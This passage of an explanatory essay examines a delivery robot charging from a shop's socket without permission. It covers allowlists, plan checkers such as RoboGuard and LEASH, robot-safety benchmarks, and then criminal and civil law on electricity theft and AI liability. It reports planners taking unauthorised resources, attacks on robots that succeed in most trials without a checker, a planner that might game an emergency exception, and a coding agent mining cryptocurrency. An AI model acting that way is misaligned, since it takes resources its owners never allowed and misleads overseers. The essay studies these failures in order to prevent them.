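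The simplest limit is a list of docks where the robot may charge. Before charging starts, a few lines of ordinary code look up the dock's identifier, and if it isn't on the list, the robot doesn't connect, however much value its planner assigns to the power. If the deploying party leaves a dock off the list by mistake, the robot can't charge there. With a list of forbidden sockets, the same mistake would let the robot take power without permission.

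Somebody has to keep the list of permitted sockets up to date. An expiry date on each entry would help, since a socket that a shop had agreed to share for three months would drop off the list automatically when that time ended. The robot would still be unable to use unlisted sockets whose owners would have agreed.

Engineers can also draw a boundary on the robot's map and forbid it to charge beyond that boundary. This works for a depot or a campus, but it is too coarse for a street. If the robot can locate itself only to within three metres, a boundary can't separate two sockets a metre apart on a wall that a shop shares with its neighbour.

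Both limits separate what a robot can do from what it may do. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark based on this distinction. In its worked example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug it can't see and needs a supervisor's approval to open the cabinet. One robot opens the cabinet without asking. Another asks, waits 1.2 seconds for approval and then opens it. Both fetch the mug, so a test of task success would rate them equally, but on a scale of 0 to 1 for respecting restrictions, the first scores 0.58 and the second 1. These numbers illustrate the scoring and don't come from an experiment.

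Qin and colleagues also score how complete a robot's log is, including whether it records who requested an action, who carried it out and which permission check applied. For each charge, the log could record the time, the place, the amount of energy and the list entry that allowed it. This wouldn't stop an unauthorised charge, but an auditor could search for charges with no matching entry before a shopkeeper complained.

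### Rules in ordinary language

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that engineers put at the start of a language model's instructions. It might cover situations that a list of docks doesn't, such as what the robot should do about a spare battery on somebody's loading bay.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI models write such rules. They started with images of everyday tasks in homes and offices. One model suggested a way to make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules against the bad ones.

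The Google DeepMind team tested the constitutions on its ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often models agree with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3% agreement, higher than with human-written constitutions or no constitution.

Written rules can miss cases, so Sermanet and colleagues use a process that automatically amends a constitution to add nuance. Amending one constitution this way raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. They don't recommend a single constitution for all robots, because laws and customs differ.

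Rules can also conflict. The team recalls Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, in which a robot has orders to collect fuel but senses danger at the fuel pool. It can't choose between obeying and protecting itself, so it circles the pool. A delivery robot forbidden to use private sockets or stop on the pavement could face a similar conflict when its battery runs low. The constitution, like a dispatcher's instructions, should specify which rule has priority.

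The ASIMOV benchmark includes a question, similar to Bostrom's paperclip example, in which an AI system must choose between taking over the world's economy and using a reasonable amount of resources. The wrong answer is so extreme that we learn little from a model's choice about whether it would take 18 cents' worth of electricity without permission.

Google DeepMind's later benchmarks focus on other risks. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which covers injuries and the physical limits of particular robots. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that every major model tested violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to reason about a robot's limits, physics and images together. Those models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are more than a year old.

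Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when uncertain. *ARC* argues that the benchmark doesn't address what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site, which is the question in the case of the shop's socket.

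### Do robots recognise property and permission?

The published descriptions of EmbodiedGovBench and the ASIMOV benchmarks mention no test of whether a robot may draw power from a particular socket. The closest test is NormAct, whose simulated scenes include private rooms and other people's belongings.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 550 scenes, each with an everyday goal that the model could reach politely or rudely, such as by waiting in a queue or pushing in. When the instructions stated the goal but not the social norm, the models' plans achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. When the instructions also stated the specific rule, compliance rose to 63.8%. In scenes involving private rooms, it rose from 0.7% (one trial in 150) to 71.3%.

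These trials suggest that whoever deploys a robot should state the rule about sockets rather than assume that the model will infer it. Even when the rule was stated, the models broke it in more than a third of trials. The three models tested, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the newest, and they only wrote plans for a simulation.

Zhao and colleagues also compared different kinds of help for Gemini 3 Pro:

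| What the model received | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 70.4% | 59.6% |

A description of the scene helped almost as much as the rule itself, while retrieved norms hardly helped. A note on the robot's map that a socket belongs to a bakery might therefore help more than a long list of general principles about property.

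Other researchers have tried to make robots work out who owns an object. In *Whose Is This?*, by Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), a language model scores each member of a household as a possible owner, using information about the members and a history of who has used each object. A statistical method called conformal prediction then turns the scores into a set of plausible owners, and the robot asks a question only if the set is too large. In a simulated home, the system identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of objects.

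The owner of an outdoor socket would be harder to identify. *COOL* (2026) tested similar reasoning in a synthetic office, and without records of how people handled objects, its system answered only 33% of ownership questions correctly. Such records would help less with a socket, because nobody carries it around and the person who uses it most may be a cleaner who doesn't pay the electricity bill. Even if the robot identified the owner correctly, it would still need to know whether the owner allowed it to charge. Asking when the evidence is unclear would work for permission too.

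### Checking a plan before it runs

The model that plans a robot's work can break a rule because the rule gets in the way of the task. A separate checker has no deliveries to complete. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe a checker called RoboGuard, which works in three steps:

1. A designer writes general rules, such as to avoid hazardous areas.
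2. A second language model, which never sees the user's instructions, applies the rules to the robot's current map and writes precise constraints, such as "never go to region 2".
3. An ordinary program compares the planner's proposal with the constraints and blocks it if it breaks one.

If the rules banned unauthorised charging and the map marked the shop's socket as private, the second step could produce the constraint "never charge at this socket". The team proved that the third step always enforces the constraints, so RoboGuard can fail only if the constraints are wrong or incomplete. To get them right in some trials, it had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon.

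Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard mainly against deliberate attempts to make a robot misbehave. In simulation, the most effective attack succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The robot still completed every safe task. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal workings, 5.2% of attempts succeeded.

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a checker with current models. The checker reviews the task, then each action, and finally certain steps that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper. Each approval covers only what the checker has just reviewed, so permission to charge at the depot in the morning would not allow the robot to charge at a shop at noon.

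The table shows how often each model caused harm or a clear risk of it, such as carrying milk over a power strip. Each simulation figure covers 276 runs, and each figure for a real robot arm covers 13.

| Model | Simulation, no checker | Simulation, with checker | Real arm, no checker | Real arm, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 15.4% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 38.5% | 0% |
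| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 15.4% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 23.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 76.9% | 38.5% |

The results on the real arm are encouraging, but after 13 runs without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 21% (with 95% confidence). The checker helped less when the planner ignored instructions or moved the arm erratically. It added under 2% to the average time and about half a cent to the cost of a run.

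Zhu and colleagues' example tasks involve physical hazards, not property, so we can only guess how well such a checker would protect a shop's electricity. Suppose it blocked about 97.5% of unauthorised draws, the same proportion of attacks that RoboGuard blocked. In the earlier example, where 160 of 1,000 robots ignored the less explicit instructions each day, about four a day would still take electricity without permission.

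That estimate assumes the map is correct. An out-of-date map would mislead both the planner and the checker. Ravichandran and colleagues list RoboGuard's need for an accurate model of the robot's surroundings as a limitation.

### When the robot may not charge

A robot that obeys its limits could run out of power on a pedestrian crossing or in front of a wheelchair ramp. This would usually be worse than taking a few cents' worth of electricity, so it is a serious objection to strict limits.

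Good planning can prevent most such cases. At the 28.7 watt-hours per mile mentioned earlier, a delivery robot needs about 57 watt-hours to reach a permitted dock two miles away. That is less than 5% of a 1,260 watt-hour battery. If the robot kept twice that amount in reserve, it would have to head back when its charge fell to about 9%. If it followed the hospital robots' rule of recharging at 25%, it could still travel about 11 miles at that point.

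The reserve won't help if the dock is broken or a closed road traps the robot. An exception for emergencies would cover these cases, but a planner designed to finish its round could do so more often by classifying every low battery as an emergency. A safer rule would let the robot use its last energy to move out of people's way and call for help, and would let a person decide on any exception.

Tests of robots rarely cover the choice between recovering alone and handing over to a human. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) scores this choice and criticises benchmarks that score only whether a robot accepts or refuses a task. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks of timely safety responses don't measure the whole process on real robots.

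Sinha and colleagues recommend two kinds of safeguard for robots in use. The robot can hand control to a person when it detects a hazardous or unfamiliar situation, or an automatic system can detect the danger and steer the robot away. They warn that handing over control too often can overwhelm operators and cause delays. An automatic safeguard avoids this, but one for a general-purpose robot would need to interpret as wide a range of situations as the robot encounters.

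Asking permission can also cost more than the electricity. If an employee paid $20 an hour takes one minute to answer, the answer costs 33 cents, while a full charge costs 18 cents. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each asked twice a day would take up 33 hours of staff time daily. The deploying party could reduce this by asking each shopkeeper once and adding the docks they approve to the permitted list.

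### Limits in the hardware

People can sometimes persuade a language model to break its rules. For this reason, Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake.

Developers already put some limits outside the model. The testing software in *Inspect Robots* (2026) includes a guard that keeps every command within the robot arm's operating limits. Google DeepMind's robotics models are designed to stop work when a person enters their area, but the company's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The company's model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits safety-critical uses, including those where a malfunction could foreseeably damage property.

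Sinha and colleagues suggest moving some protection into the hardware, using sensors that authenticate their data, watermarks that reveal fake sensor inputs, and devices that detect tampering before it affects the robot's models. These would make it harder to fool a robot about where it is or which dock it has reached. The researchers also point out that a robot can't reason about hazards its sensors can't perceive. Ownership poses a similar problem, as it did for Marvin's plug sensor.

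The maker could give the robot a charging connector that fits only its own docks. A more flexible option is a small controller between the charging port and the battery that lets current through only after verifying the dock's digital signature. Electric cars can already check a charger's certificate in a similar way. The planner could still drive the robot to the shop's outlet and plug it in, but the battery would not charge.

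It would still matter who can approve docks. If whoever deploys the robot can approve any dock, they can approve one on somebody else's wall. If only the maker can approve docks, a shopkeeper who is happy to share a socket can't let the robot use it without the maker's help.

An emergency brake needs a connection to the charging circuit. If it only locks the wheels, a robot that is already plugged in will keep drawing power.

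## Is taking electricity a crime, and can a machine commit it?

If a robot's built-in limits fail and it charges from a shop's outlet, the shopkeeper might call the police. Taking electricity without permission is a crime in most countries, but in the early decades of electric power judges disagreed about whether it could be stolen. Theft traditionally meant carrying off someone else's movable property, such as a horse or a purse. Electricity did not clearly fit that definition, because nobody can pick up a current and taking it leaves the wire in place.

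### Is electricity a thing?

Germany's highest court, the Reichsgericht, ruled in 1896 and 1899 that electricity was not a thing, so taking it could not be theft. German judges may not extend a criminal offence to similar conduct outside its wording, because people should be able to tell from the statute what is punishable. In *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons?*, a law article about phone charging, Brodowski (2010) calls these rulings the best-known example of this rule.

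The German parliament then debated a bill for the first time on 27 February 1900 and passed it on 23 March, according to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Elektrizität*, an index to the debates. The *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit* (1900), dated 9 April, punished anyone who drew another's electrical energy through a conductor not intended for that purpose, intending to appropriate it unlawfully. The Act made this a separate offence and left the definition of theft unchanged. A later version is now section 248c of the criminal code.

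The Supreme Court of the Philippines, then under American rule, took the other view in *The United States vs. Ignacio Carlos* (1911). The Manila electric company suspected Carlos of using more electricity than his meter showed, so it installed a second meter on a pole outside to measure the same current.

| Meter | 15 March 1909 | 3 March 1910 | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, on the pole | 218 kWh | 2,718 kWh | 2,500 kWh |
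| Inside the house | 745 kWh | 968 kWh | 223 kWh |

Carlos's own expert conceded that two such meters should differ by 5% at most. Police also found a device for diverting current in a cabinet near the inside meter. The court upheld a prison sentence of more than a year and eight months. It reasoned that the law already treated taking gas as theft, and that electricity, like gas, was merchandise that companies bought and sold. Its test for whether something could be stolen was "whether it is capable of appropriation by another than the owner".

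Carlos also argued that the company had consented, because it kept supplying him after it became suspicious. The court replied that passively tolerating the taking was not consent. By the same reasoning, a shopkeeper does not give the robot permission by noticing it one night and waiting to see whether it comes back.

One judge, Moreland, dissented, arguing that a current is only a condition of the wire. He imagined two pile drivers, machines that lift a heavy weight and drop it on a post. One owner leaves the weight raised overnight, and a neighbour releases it and uses its fall to lift the weight on the other machine. The first owner still has the weight, so in Moreland's view nobody has stolen anything. But the first owner does lose something, because he must now pay to lift the weight again. Moreland's stronger argument was that a Manila ordinance already made taking electricity without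 permission a lesser offence. Like the German judges, he thought any change to the definition of theft should come from the legislature.

In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court considered the case of a customer who sometimes switched off his meter to get free electricity. It ruled that electricity was a "good" that someone could steal, because people can control it. Dommering (2013), in *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest*, objects that no particular portion of the electricity in a wire belongs to one customer. On this view, the customer took the company's ability to measure his use rather than electricity. That is a reasonable description of meter fraud, but it doesn't fit the robot at the shop's wall, where the meter works and the shopkeeper pays.

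Dutch judges have since applied the idea of control to computers. In 1996 they held that copied computer data were not a good, because the owner still had them. In 2012 they upheld a theft conviction against a youth who, with an accomplice, had beaten and threatened a 13-year-old into handing over a virtual amulet and mask in the online game RuneScape. The victim had lost control of both objects. On the same day the court held that phone credit could be stolen too. An AI agent's use of someone's prepaid computing credit would be more like taking phone credit than copying data.

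Other courts still disagreed. In *Nagaiya v. Jayasekere* (1927), three judges in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, held that electric current was not movable property and that nobody could steal it.

In 1937 the Supreme Court of Illinois decided *People v. Menagas*. Prosecutors had accused Gust Menagas of stealing 70,601 kWh from the utility Commonwealth Edison, enough to charge a Starship delivery robot about 56,000 times. They valued the electricity at 3 cents per kWh, or about $2,118 in total. An engineer testified that electrons flow from the generator, through a lamp or motor, and back to the generator. The defence therefore argued that the utility had got all its electrons back.

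The court answered that the missing property was energy, which the lamp or motor uses up. A utility can measure and sell energy, and a thief can carry it off along a wire or store it in a battery. The Illinois theft statute covered any personal property that someone could take away, tangible or not. The judges sent the case back to the lower court, so their ruling doesn't establish that Menagas took the power. A robot that drives off with a full battery fits the court's description of taking energy even better than a person lighting a lamp does.

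### England's separate offence

English judges decided in *Low v Blease* (1975) that electricity was not property under the law of theft. Magistrates had convicted a trespasser of burglary for stealing electricity by making a phone call from somebody else's premises, and the appeal court quashed the conviction. Taking electricity in England is still a different offence from theft, although taking gas is theft, according to *Theft of fuel*, guidance from the anti-poverty charity CPAG.

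Parliament had dealt with electricity separately since 1882. The Larceny Act 1916 punished anyone who "maliciously or fraudulently" abstracted or used it, according to the Irish Statute Book's *Abstracting of electricity*. Section 13 of the *Theft Act 1968* replaced this with an offence that applies to anyone who "dishonestly uses without due authority" any electricity, or dishonestly causes it to be wasted or diverted. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

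The defendant must have used, wasted or diverted electricity. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone tampered with a meter, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Theft Act Offences*, so plugging into a socket is enough. Covering all three acts avoids a problem that arose in Papua New Guinea. The defence there argued that prosecutors had charged a man with diverting power but had proved only that he abstracted it, and the judge reluctantly agreed.

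A person who uses electricity must also lack due authority, which for the shop's socket would normally have to come from the shopkeeper.

Dishonesty is usually the hardest part to prove. A court first asks what the defendant knew or believed, and then whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest in light of that. In *Boggeln v Williams* (1978), a man reconnected his own supply after the electricity board had cut it off. He told the board beforehand, left the meter running and believed he would be able to pay. The courts accepted that he was not dishonest. Judges used a more lenient test at the time, but his openness and the running meter would still help him today. A robot company that told shopkeepers about each charge and paid for it would have a similar defence, though being willing to pay for something does not always make it honest to take it.

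Before the Computer Misuse Act 1990, prosecutors also used section 13 against hacking. They charged some people who misused computers with abstracting electricity, since a computer uses power whenever it runs a program. The charge had little to do with the harm. A hacker might read thousands of private messages while using less than a penny's worth of electricity. The 1990 Act made unauthorised access to a computer an offence in itself, which would now be the more natural charge against someone who ran programs on another person's servers.

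### When the amount is tiny

Section 13 sets no minimum amount. The artist who charged his phone on a London train in 2015 had reportedly taken £0.00052 worth of electricity. AllAboutLaw reports that police handcuffed him on the platform and took him to a police station before dropping the electricity allegation. In 2018 the train operator introduced sockets for passengers to use.

In 2009, an employer in Germany dismissed a worker for charging a phone at work, which used an estimated €0.00014 of electricity, but later withdrew the dismissal. Brodowski argues that such charging is normally not a crime, because a socket provided for electrical appliances in general is a conductor intended for taking power. Plugging in the wrong appliance may break a contract, but it doesn't change what the socket is intended for. Many other German lawyers disagree and ask whether the owner had forbidden that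 particular use.

This dispute could decide a robot's case in Germany. If the shopkeeper installed the outdoor socket for any appliance, charging the robot there might not be a crime under Brodowski's reading, even without permission. That argument would be weaker for a drone that clamped itself to a power line, because the grid operator never intended anyone to take power that way.

Prosecutors can also choose not to pursue small cases. In Germany, they normally need a complaint from the victim or a public interest in prosecuting such cases, and can drop them even then. In England in 1980, a member of Parliament asked how many prosecutions there had been for stealing 3½ pence worth of electricity. The minister replied that the official figures did not include the value of the electricity stolen (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 1980).

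The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors in theft cases to weigh the financial loss, the effect on the victim and how common the crime is. Courts in Hong Kong, which has almost the same offence, have indicated that a fine may be enough for a simple reconnection at home, but that sophistication and danger to others affect the sentence, according to CLIC's *Abstracting of electricity*. A prosecutor would probably ignore one robot that took 18 cents' worth of electricity, but would find it harder to ignore a fleet that did so every night across a city, especially after shopkeepers had complained.

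### Could the robot be guilty?

A robot can use electricity without authority, but section 13 applies to "a person". In English statutes that word normally includes companies, but not machines.

The test for dishonesty is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because a defendant can now be found dishonest without having realised that ordinary people would disapprove. Suppose the robot's log shows that its map marked the socket as private and that its planner selected the socket anyway. If that record counts as knowledge, a court could apply the rest of the test to the robot much as it would to a person. It is disputed whether the record should count, since a planner can use the label "private" in a calculation without understanding what it means to the shopkeeper.

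The lawyer Gabriel Hallevy argued in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that an AI system could itself be criminally liable if it met every element of an offence. But convicting a robot would probably achieve little, because it has no money to pay a fine and locking it up would mainly punish its owner. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argued in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that punishing AI is more coherent than critics suppose, but concluded that more modest changes to the law would be better.

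### Which people could be guilty?

The easiest person to convict would be a dispatcher who knew the socket was private and ordered the robot to use it. The robot would be a tool. A programmer could probably commit the offence too, by writing a rule to charge at any socket while knowing that many owners had not agreed. An engineer who wrote the same rule for a hospital that owned all its chargers would not be dishonest, even if somebody later moved the robots to a street.

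Proof could still be difficult. The Philippine court inferred that Carlos was responsible for the device in his cabinet partly because its only use was to divert current from the meter. A robot's charging plug has an obvious lawful use, so prosecutors would need the command log, the software or a witness to show what someone intended.

A person can also commit a crime through someone who doesn't know about it. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, where the nurse's own small child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although neither the nurse nor the nurse's child had meant any harm.

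A similar argument could apply to an employee who falsely marked the shop's socket as shared on the robot's map. The robot would follow the map, and a dispatcher who checked it would honestly believe that the shop had agreed. Even if the employee never used any of the electricity, prosecutors could argue that the employee dishonestly caused it "to be diverted" by making the false entry.

The law is less clear about a manager who discovers the charging and lets it continue. English law does not usually punish people for doing nothing. One exception is *R v Miller* (1983), in which a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. He was guilty of arson because he had created the danger and then failed to deal with it. A court might not extend that reasoning from a fire to a few cents' worth of electricity.

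Prosecutors would have a better case if the manager learned that the robot charges at the shop every night and then sent it on the same round without changing anything. Sending it out again would be a new act, done with knowledge of what would probably follow. A letter of complaint from the shopkeeper would make that knowledge easier to prove. Deliberately avoiding the logs would not necessarily protect the manager, because English courts can treat people who shut their eyes to the obvious as if they knew. Merely failing to check the logs would not be enough for a court to treat the manager that way.

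Charging the manager with helping the robot would probably fail, because there must normally be a crime to help with. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus driver reversed on his conductor's signals and hit two pedestrians. The driver was not guilty of careless driving, so the conductor could not be guilty of helping him commit it. A robot can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would instead have to show that the manager personally used or diverted the electricity through the robot.

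### When nobody is guilty

In the case at the centre of the alignment debate, the robot's planner selects the socket. Its developers rewarded it for deliveries and never tested it near private sockets. Nobody told it to plug in or knew that it had. The developers may have been careless, but carelessness is not dishonesty, and the German offence also requires an intention to appropriate the energy. So nobody has committed the crime, even though the robot took the shopkeeper's electricity without permission. The result would usually be the same if the robot plugged in because of an outdated map, since everyone would have honestly believed that the shop had agreed.

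Prosecuting the company may not solve this. An English court can treat a sufficiently senior manager's dishonesty as the company's own, but it does not normally add together what different employees knew. An engineer might know that the robots will use any socket within reach, while a dispatcher knows only that the route passes a row of shops. Neither employee is dishonest, so the company isn't either. Some American federal courts have combined employees' knowledge, but knowing that something could happen does not amount to intending it.

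Hallevy proposed that programmers and users could be liable for crimes they did not intend, if those crimes were a natural and probable consequence of what they did. This rule would give developers a strong reason to test their robots near private sockets. It would also allow a court to convict somebody of a dishonesty offence for a mistake in testing, which seems too harsh when the loss is 18 cents.

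A legislature could instead create an offence for the company. Since September 2025, a large organisation in Britain has been criminally liable if an employee or agent commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. That law requires a human fraudster, so it would not cover the robot, but Parliament could write a similar one for machines. A company could then defend itself by showing that it had kept its list of permitted sockets up to date and searched its logs for unauthorised charging. Without such a law, if the planner took a shopkeeper's electricity when nobody had told it to, the shopkeeper would have to rely on a civil claim for compensation.

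## Who is liable when a deployed machine takes power or goods?

If a robot takes a shopkeeper's electricity, the shopkeeper can sue for money even if nobody has committed a crime. Most civil claims don't require dishonesty, and in California and England the shopkeeper has to show only that the facts are more likely true than not. Finding a rule that fits is harder, because many rules about damage don't cover a loss that is only a higher bill.

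### Who owes the utility?

The electricity supplier has the simplest claim. It has to prove that the shop holds the account, that a contract or tariff sets the price, and that the meter recorded the energy. The shop owes the money no matter who used the power, and must then try to recover it from the company that deployed the robot.

That company has no contract with the shop, although a sign by the socket might create one. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court made a driver pay £85 for overstaying in a car park by almost an hour, because signs displayed the charge and he had accepted it by parking there. A price displayed next to the socket could bind a person who plugged in. A robot company could argue that none of its employees had seen the sign, but that argument would be weaker if the shopkeeper had written to the company with the price and the company had kept sending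 the robot.

If the robot had instead connected to the street cable, ahead of the shop's meter, the utility would have the claim, and some legislatures have made that claim easy to bring. England's Electricity Act 1989 lets a network operator recover the value of the electricity from whoever took it. California lets a utility claim three times its loss, plus legal fees, from anyone who diverts its electricity. Neither law helps the shopkeeper when the robot takes metered power, because the utility has already delivered that power and billed the shop for it.

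A Belgian case shows how a network operator can charge for electricity taken without permission. Fluvius Antwerpen billed a man, known in the case as MX, €813.41 for electricity he had used at home over 27 months without a supply contract. It based the bill on meter readings from the start and end of that period. The bill included €131.45 of value added tax (VAT), which businesses add to the price of what they sell, so a magistrate asked whether taking electricity unlawfully could count as a sale.

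In April 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a network operator's supply of electricity is a taxable supply of goods "even if involuntary and the result of unlawful conduct", according to VATupdate's *ECJ C-677/21 (Fluvius Antwerpen)*. The court reasoned that unlawful use is a risk inherent in running a network, so charging for it is part of the operator's business.

The ruling settles who owes tax but does not make the taking lawful. *Fluvius Antwerpen*, an article by a tax scholar, argues that the ruling either contradicts earlier cases or must be read very narrowly because of Belgium's unusual energy rules. On a narrow reading, a shopkeeper who recovers a few cents from a robot company has not made a taxable sale, because a shop doesn't run an electricity network. The shop's supplier will already have charged the shop VAT on the same electricity.

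### Taking goods and using equipment

Conversion is the nearest civil counterpart to theft. The claimant must have had a right to possess the property, and the defendant must have deliberately dealt with it in a way inconsistent with that right. An honest mistake is no defence. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a company that registered internet addresses had handed over a valuable one because it believed a forged letter. A federal appeals court applying California law held that the company could still be liable for conversion.

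Conversion fits stolen goods well. If a humanoid robot takes a full battery pack from a neighbouring warehouse and leaves its empty one behind, the neighbour could claim the value of the full pack, and the empty one would at most reduce the damages. Conversion is harder to apply to electricity, because the House of Lords confirmed in *OBG v Allan* (2007) that English law limits it to tangible property, which may not include a current in a wire. California courts are more willing to apply conversion to intangible things.

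Trespass to goods covers lesser interference, such as using someone's equipment without taking it away. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court ruled that a former employee had not committed trespass by sending critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, because the emails had neither damaged the company's computers nor impaired their functioning. Under that test, an AI agent's cryptocurrency mining would probably count as trespass if it slowed the owner's work on a busy server. If the agent used only idle capacity at night, the mining might not count, and the owner would need another legal claim for the electricity.

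Both claims require a deliberate act by the defendant. The company in *Kremen* meant to hand over the address, though it was wrong about who was asking. If a robot's planner selects a private socket and nobody at the robot company knows, the law is unsettled on whether the company has deliberately done anything to the shop's property. A court could treat the robot's act as the company's own, much as it would if the company had used a simpler tool.

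### Carelessness and the higher bill

A defendant can be negligent without acting deliberately. The claimant must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take it, and so caused a kind of damage the law recognises. In California, people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) sets out. A company might fall short of ordinary care if it never tested its robots near private sockets or if it ignored a shopkeeper's complaint.

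The last requirement causes the most difficulty, because courts may refuse to compensate a financial loss that does not result from damage to the claimant's property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the cable that supplied a factory. The English Court of Appeal let the factory recover £368 for damaged metal in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused another £1,767 for four batches that the factory could not make while the power was off, because this was pure economic loss. The California Supreme Court took a similar view in 2019, when it ruled that businesses near a leaking gas storage facility could not claim for lost income alone.

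A shopkeeper's higher electricity bill also looks like pure economic loss. The shopkeeper could reasonably argue that the robot used up something the shop had bought, which is closer to losing property than to losing customers. But it is much easier to claim for a melted socket than for the electricity the robot took.

### Why a robot is not an employee

An employer is usually liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a robot company's dispatcher orders a robot to use a shop's socket without permission, the shopkeeper can therefore sue the company and need not show that its managers did anything wrong.

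The rule that an employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits doesn't extend to a robot. An employee is a person who has agreed to work for somebody, and a robot can neither make that agreement nor commit a wrong. It also isn't an agent in the legal sense, despite the term "AI agent". The Restatement, an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship between persons and treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it.

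Arguing that a machine acted on its own may do little to protect the company that deployed it. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". As the California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts, a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$812.02 in damages and fees. The airline was responsible for what was on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

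### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California has since ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (*California AB 316*, 2025, from AGORA, a database of AI legislation). The rule covers both the robot's maker and whoever deploys it.

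The law removes one defence but doesn't give the shopkeeper a new claim. The committee found no defendant who had used the defence successfully, so the law's practical effect may be small. CITED, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it would not make any claimant's case easier to prove.

TechNet, a technology trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The enacted text prevents that by preserving "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability" and letting a defendant show that someone else was partly at fault. The robot company could still argue that an intruder sent the command, that the shop mistakenly listed its socket as shared, or that the maker supplied faulty software.

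The company could also argue that no careful company would have expected the robot to use a shop's socket. This is close to the forbidden defence that the robot acted alone, but it denies carelessness rather than responsibility for the act. Much of the evidence would be the same for both, so a judge will have to let a company explain that its robot had never left a dock in two years of testing, but not let it argue that the robot is therefore to blame.

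A company will find it harder to call such behaviour unforeseeable now that Sinha and colleagues have published a warning that general-purpose robots might seek resources, and a coding agent has mined cryptocurrency on its developers' chips. The company could still point out that no robot is publicly known to have taken power on its own initiative.

### Defective products in the European Union

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates this rule for software and AI. It covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026). Robots already in service by then stay under the old rules.

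EU countries have to write the directive into national law. Germany's parliament scheduled its final vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). From 9 December, the law will cover apps, other software and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

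Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to or destruction of property, and loss of data. They cannot claim for property used only for work, or for any data used for work. The European Union adds in the preamble that pure economic loss alone should not make a manufacturer liable.

An unpaid power bill therefore almost certainly falls outside the directive. A court would be more likely to see a higher bill as economic loss than as destroyed property. A householder might argue that the robot destroyed their property by using up electricity, because the directive's definition of "product" includes electricity. But the definition is there to make producers liable for defective electricity, such as a surge that ruins a television. A shop couldn't use the argument anyway, because it uses its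 electricity for business.

| Loss caused by a defective robot | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The robot's plug overheats and burns a passer-by | Yes |
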